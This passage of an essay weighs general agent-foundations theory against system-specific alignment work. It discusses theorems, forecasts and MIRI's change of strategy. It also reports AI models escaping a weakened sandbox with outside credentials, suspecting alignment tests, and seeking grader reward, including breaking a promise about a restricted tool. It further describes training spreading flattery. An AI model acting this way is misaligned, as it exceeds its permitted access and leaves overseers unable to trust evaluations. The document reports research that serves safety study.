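They worry that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless something regularly corrects them. Physicists are the usual example of people who make progress on deep problems by thinking, but they can usually test their theories. Where they can't, as with much of string theory, they have argued for decades about whether the research is worth continuing. Any complicated system also has many mathematical models that look plausible but miss something essential. A theory that leaves out how developers train AI systems may be one of these, and its authors could spend years proving correct theorems about it.

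Wentworth replies that feedback helps only if it measures the right thing, which was the point of his glider example. For instance, a developer who trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests may have taught it to behave well only in tests. Wentworth suspects that researchers drift towards problems where progress is easy, whether or not those are the problems that need solving.

tsvibt gives the same warning, and includes mathematics in it. He tells researchers that if they discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things", they will stumble around under the streetlight too. A theorem about an idealised agent can be attractive for the same reason as a benchmark score, since in both cases it is clear when one has succeeded.

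The reply shows that experiments can mislead, but it doesn't give the theorist a better check. Wentworth proposes one in his 2025 update to *The Plan*, which is to test his ideas about abstraction on ordinary physical systems, such as a gas in a box. Any small uncertainty about the molecules' speeds grows with each collision. After a short while, nobody can predict the motion of individual molecules, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, because it follows from the physics of the gas. If all minds must summarise a gas in the same way, they may have to share other summaries too, and researchers can look for these without waiting for advanced AI.

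Commenters on the update question how much such examples can show. Wentworth observes that almost every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consists of parts joined by lines, and he asks whether this is the natural format for describing the world. One commenter suggests that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. A computer simulation of methanol's molecules can reproduce its freezing point of −98°C, but no textbook has a diagram explaining why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need a vast number of arrows. So the pattern may come from the limits of human readers. If it does, collecting more textbook diagrams would only make a theorist more confident in the wrong explanation.

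Another commenter thinks Wentworth moves straight from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle. This commenter would first study particular words in detail. For instance, a particular tree and the concept of a tree seem to be different sorts of thing, and a theory that treats them alike is probably a premature generalisation.

These criticisms concern the choice of evidence, and Wentworth's programme allows a better test. He proposes to train neural networks of several designs on images or video of the real world, then check whether they represent the same things in the same way. If they don't, that would be evidence against the idea that all minds share certain summaries. But researchers can run this test only on existing networks, so the general theory would need some of the same interpretability tools as system-specific work.

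### There may be too little time

Someone could accept every premise so far and still reject the conclusion because there may not be enough time. If the general theory would take twenty years and a complete set of patches would take forty, the theory is easier, but neither would be ready for a deadline two years away.

In 2021, Wentworth's median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 10 to 15 years. He said in *The Plan* that he would change strategy substantially only when about 18 to 24 months remained. He expected to need less than a year to assemble a solution from whatever people understood by then, and he added a margin for mistakes. Until that point, he thought even partial progress on the theory would be worth more than anything else he could do.

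By one prominent forecast, that point has passed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected this stage soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

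They changed their minds largely because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecast appeared less than 14 months before the end of 2027.

The two dates aren't exactly comparable, because a superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from the AGI Wentworth had in mind. But such a system would probably speed up the development of its successors, which would leave little time to finish a theory that needs many more years.

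Wentworth has also become less optimistic since 2021. In that year he expected alignment to become a field with agreed questions and tools within about five years, and gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would change in this way, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he and his collaborator describe their main task as finding the "next foothold" for a theory of abstraction, and say they don't yet know what it will look like.

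Even so, they intend to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game". If time is short, they expect to hand part of the research to AI systems. Wentworth's rule in 2021 was to develop the theory until time ran out. He later argued that even when AI does much of the work, people will need enough understanding to tell real progress from plausible rubbish, and he expects this to be the main bottleneck.

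It is a good argument for understanding, but it doesn't clearly favour a general theory of agency. People can rerun an experiment that an AI system reports, and they can have a computer check a mathematical proof. It is much harder to check whether the definitions in the proof capture what people mean by an agent or a goal, and a theory of agency depends on that. So a team with a year left and many AI researchers might do better to give them problems whose answers are easy to check. Wentworth would object that those may be the wrong problems, and that the team would need the theory to know whether they are.

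tsvibt belongs to neither camp. He advises researchers to generalise boldly whenever an idea fails. Someone who concludes that studying neurons is too indirect a way to learn about human minds, for example, should ask whether every indirect method has the same fault, including attempts to interpret neural networks. The bold conclusion will often be wrong, but it gives the researcher something to test. On method he is therefore close to Wentworth, but after about a decade of work on the problem he still expects most agent foundations research to pay off too slowly.

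He can imagine some other approach that would solve alignment within 50 years, but he doesn't know what it is and thinks nobody else does either. He therefore thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more capable. He also thinks increasing human intelligence is more worthwhile than working on alignment directly, since more intelligent people might find what current researchers have missed. Both proposals depend on gaining time, and the forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

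## What have general theory and system-specific work each delivered?

If alignment works like Pólya's octahedron, a general result about agents should make some particular alignment problem easier. Researchers have proved general theorems, but the two below have not yet helped with a deployed AI system. System-specific work has produced large measured improvements, though nobody can be sure they will last. Some of the most promising work falls between these two approaches, such as research on which habits training tends to produce in AI systems.

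### A capable agent must have a model of its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a selection theorem, to use Wentworth's term. It shows that an agent able to reach many multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that an outsider can recover these predictions from the agent's behaviour.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

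Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an outsider wants to learn this figure from the agent. The outsider asks it to press the button 100 times, shutting the door after each success, and offers two targets: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent has to commit to one target with its first move. If k is 50, a capable agent picks "more than 50", and if k is 90, it picks "at most 90". Its choice switches when k is near 70, which reveals the probability.

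An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the possible error is about 0.07 for n = 101 and about 0.02 for n = 1,001, so agents that can handle longer tasks must have more accurate models. But when P is 0.01 and n is 101, the possible error is 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. If an agent aims only at the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

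Like the octahedron solution, the theorem leaves out details of the particular case, since it doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent. It also improves on the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that, under the 1970 theorem, even a controller that does the same thing in every state could count as a "model".

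The result could make it easier to get the accurate world models that some proposals for safe AI require. People would use these models to check an agent's plans before it acts. Such models are extremely hard to write by hand, but according to the theorem, a sufficiently capable agent already contains one.

So far, Richens and colleagues have recovered world models from agents only in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. That environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, whereas a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The paper leaves methods for larger environments to future work. It also assumes that the agent sees everything, a limit that *General Agents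 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

For alignment, the harder assumption to drop is that the agent tries to achieve the goal someone gives it. If an AI system secretly pursued something else, its choices between targets could mislead the outsider. Alignment researchers want to find out whether a system pursues the goals people give it, but the theorem assumes that it does.

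### When two minds can share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that another has an equivalent of its concepts. Two minds can make the same predictions while explaining them with different hidden quantities, or *latents*. If an AI system's latents had no connection to human concepts, people would struggle to tell it what they want or to understand its plans.

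Take two distant pockets of gas at the same steady temperature. The temperature meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the temperature, the details of one pocket give no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** someone can work out the temperature from either pocket alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two pockets, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

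The proof is short. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two pockets have in common. Either pocket reveals the temperature, so the temperature is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob could use a complete description of either pocket as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of both descriptions only if each pocket alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

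If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the theorem gives a reason to expect some human concepts to have a translation inside the system, but it doesn't show where in the network to find them. It also applies only to observations that the person and the system predict in the same way, so it offers no guarantee where the system predicts better than people do.

Some situations have no natural latent. Suppose two witnesses each report whether a car was red or blue, both answers are equally common, and the witnesses disagree one time in ten. All four combinations of answers occur, so the only quantity that can be determined with certainty from either report alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the witnesses usually agree.

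The theorem tolerates small errors. If the witnesses disagree one time in a thousand, the first report is very nearly a natural latent, because someone who hears the second report has only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the first. If they disagree one time in ten, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, almost half that of a fair coin toss.

Wentworth and Lorell cite earlier evidence that neural networks share many concepts with people and with one another, but they don't apply the theorem to a deployed model. Their examples are simple quantities such as temperature, colour and the bias of a coin. To use the theorem in alignment, someone would have to show that a concept like honesty meets both conditions, and then do the system-specific work of finding it in a particular network.

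### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI, where much of agent foundations began, now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built AI that could cause human extinction. They wanted governments to agree to halt the development of such systems, and public interest in AI risk had made this seem more worth trying.

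MIRI changed course because, after about a decade of experience in the subject, it no longer expected a general theory to arrive soon enough. It was also pessimistic about system-specific work. Its decision therefore doesn't show that a general theory is impossible or useless.

### A large fall in sandbox escapes

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models are a good example of what system-specific work can achieve. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment where an AI system can act without affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these results:

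| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's rate is less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's. Lower ability is unlikely to explain the drop, since *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is also better at finding security flaws. Agent foundations has not produced a comparable change in a real system.

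The low rate held across two models, but this is only weak evidence that patches carry over, because the same company made both models and they were only one step apart. The rates also don't show which change in training caused the fall, so nobody can use them to predict whether the rate would stay low under a new training method.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

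Two models with the same escape rate can differ in how safe they are when they don't suspect a test. For example, one model might never leave the sandbox when it suspects a test, but leave 30% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, it will escape in 3% of them overall. A second model that escapes 3% of the time whatever it believes would get the same score, but would be a tenth as likely to escape when it doesn't suspect a test.

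### Testing what a model is trying to please

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a closely related problem. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The paper calls the second *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

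A model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They wrote articles and textbooks as if certain claims were true, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

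The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The user's preference is always the opposite of the grader's, so a model can't produce this gap by following the user's preference.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while all versions sided about equally with each of the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish the task. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, but that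 belief made little difference to an early version.

The researchers checked the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. They also trained three models to favour a known authority, and the measure identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

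These results don't show how reward-seeking a finished model is, because developers add safety training before release. But they give developers a way to investigate why a model scores well on a test. Højmark and colleagues took their question from earlier conceptual work about models that behave well only because of how people grade them. They answered it without using a theory that also covers bacteria or firms.

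### A theory of which habits training favours

A natural next question is why reward-seeking grows. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This is a general theory, but it covers trained models rather than all agents.

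Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose a model gives ten equally likely answers, five right and five wrong. Four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones flatter the user, so half of all answers contain flattery. Training that rewards only correctness then makes each right answer 1.5 times as likely and each wrong one half as likely. The share with flattery rises to (4 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5)/10 = 65%.

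Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this *trait hitchhiking*. They derived a formula for it and found that they had recovered the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. In the example it is 0.65 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.15, which matches the rise from 50% to 65%. When Soubki and colleagues tried the formula on language models in training, its estimates closely tracked how the traits changed.

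The equation comes closer than either theorem to Wentworth's hope that one theory could cover organisms and AI systems. But it is so general because it assumes very little. It relates a trait's spread to the covariance without predicting the covariance, so researchers still have to measure that in each model.

The framework by van der Weij and colleagues yields a riskier prediction. With the same total computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. A model with 1,000 rounds of training spread over ten environments gets 100 rounds to learn the tricks that work in each. If the same rounds are spread over 1,000 environments, it gets only one round in each, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety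 can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Skills unrelated to pleasing a grader, such as arithmetic, are also useful in many environments, so variety could favour honest competence just as well. The o3 experiment can't show which is right, because later versions had simply had more training. Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on several training set-ups, but a framework can describe past changes correctly without settling whether this prediction is true. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same computing budget on different numbers of environments, then compare their grader gaps. If the prediction held, developers could use it to choose safer training mixtures before building a model, which is the kind of help a general result should give.

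### Does AI make theory cheaper?

AI systems can now do much of the work of proving theorems. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

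That problem already had a precise statement, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. A theory of agency has no such statement yet, and AI seems less reliable at finding the right general problem, a step Pólya considered the main achievement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

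Proofs that are quick to produce can still help people find better definitions. A researcher who suspects that training favours modular networks could write down ten versions of the claim and ask an AI system to prove or refute each one. Refuting a bad version might take an afternoon instead of a year, and the failed proofs could suggest a better one, as they did with the Fibonacci numbers. The researcher would still have to judge whether the surviving version describes real networks.

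AI also makes system-specific work easier, since the same models can write code and run experiments. General theory gains an advantage only if the difficulty of producing proofs was holding it back more than a shortage of good questions was.
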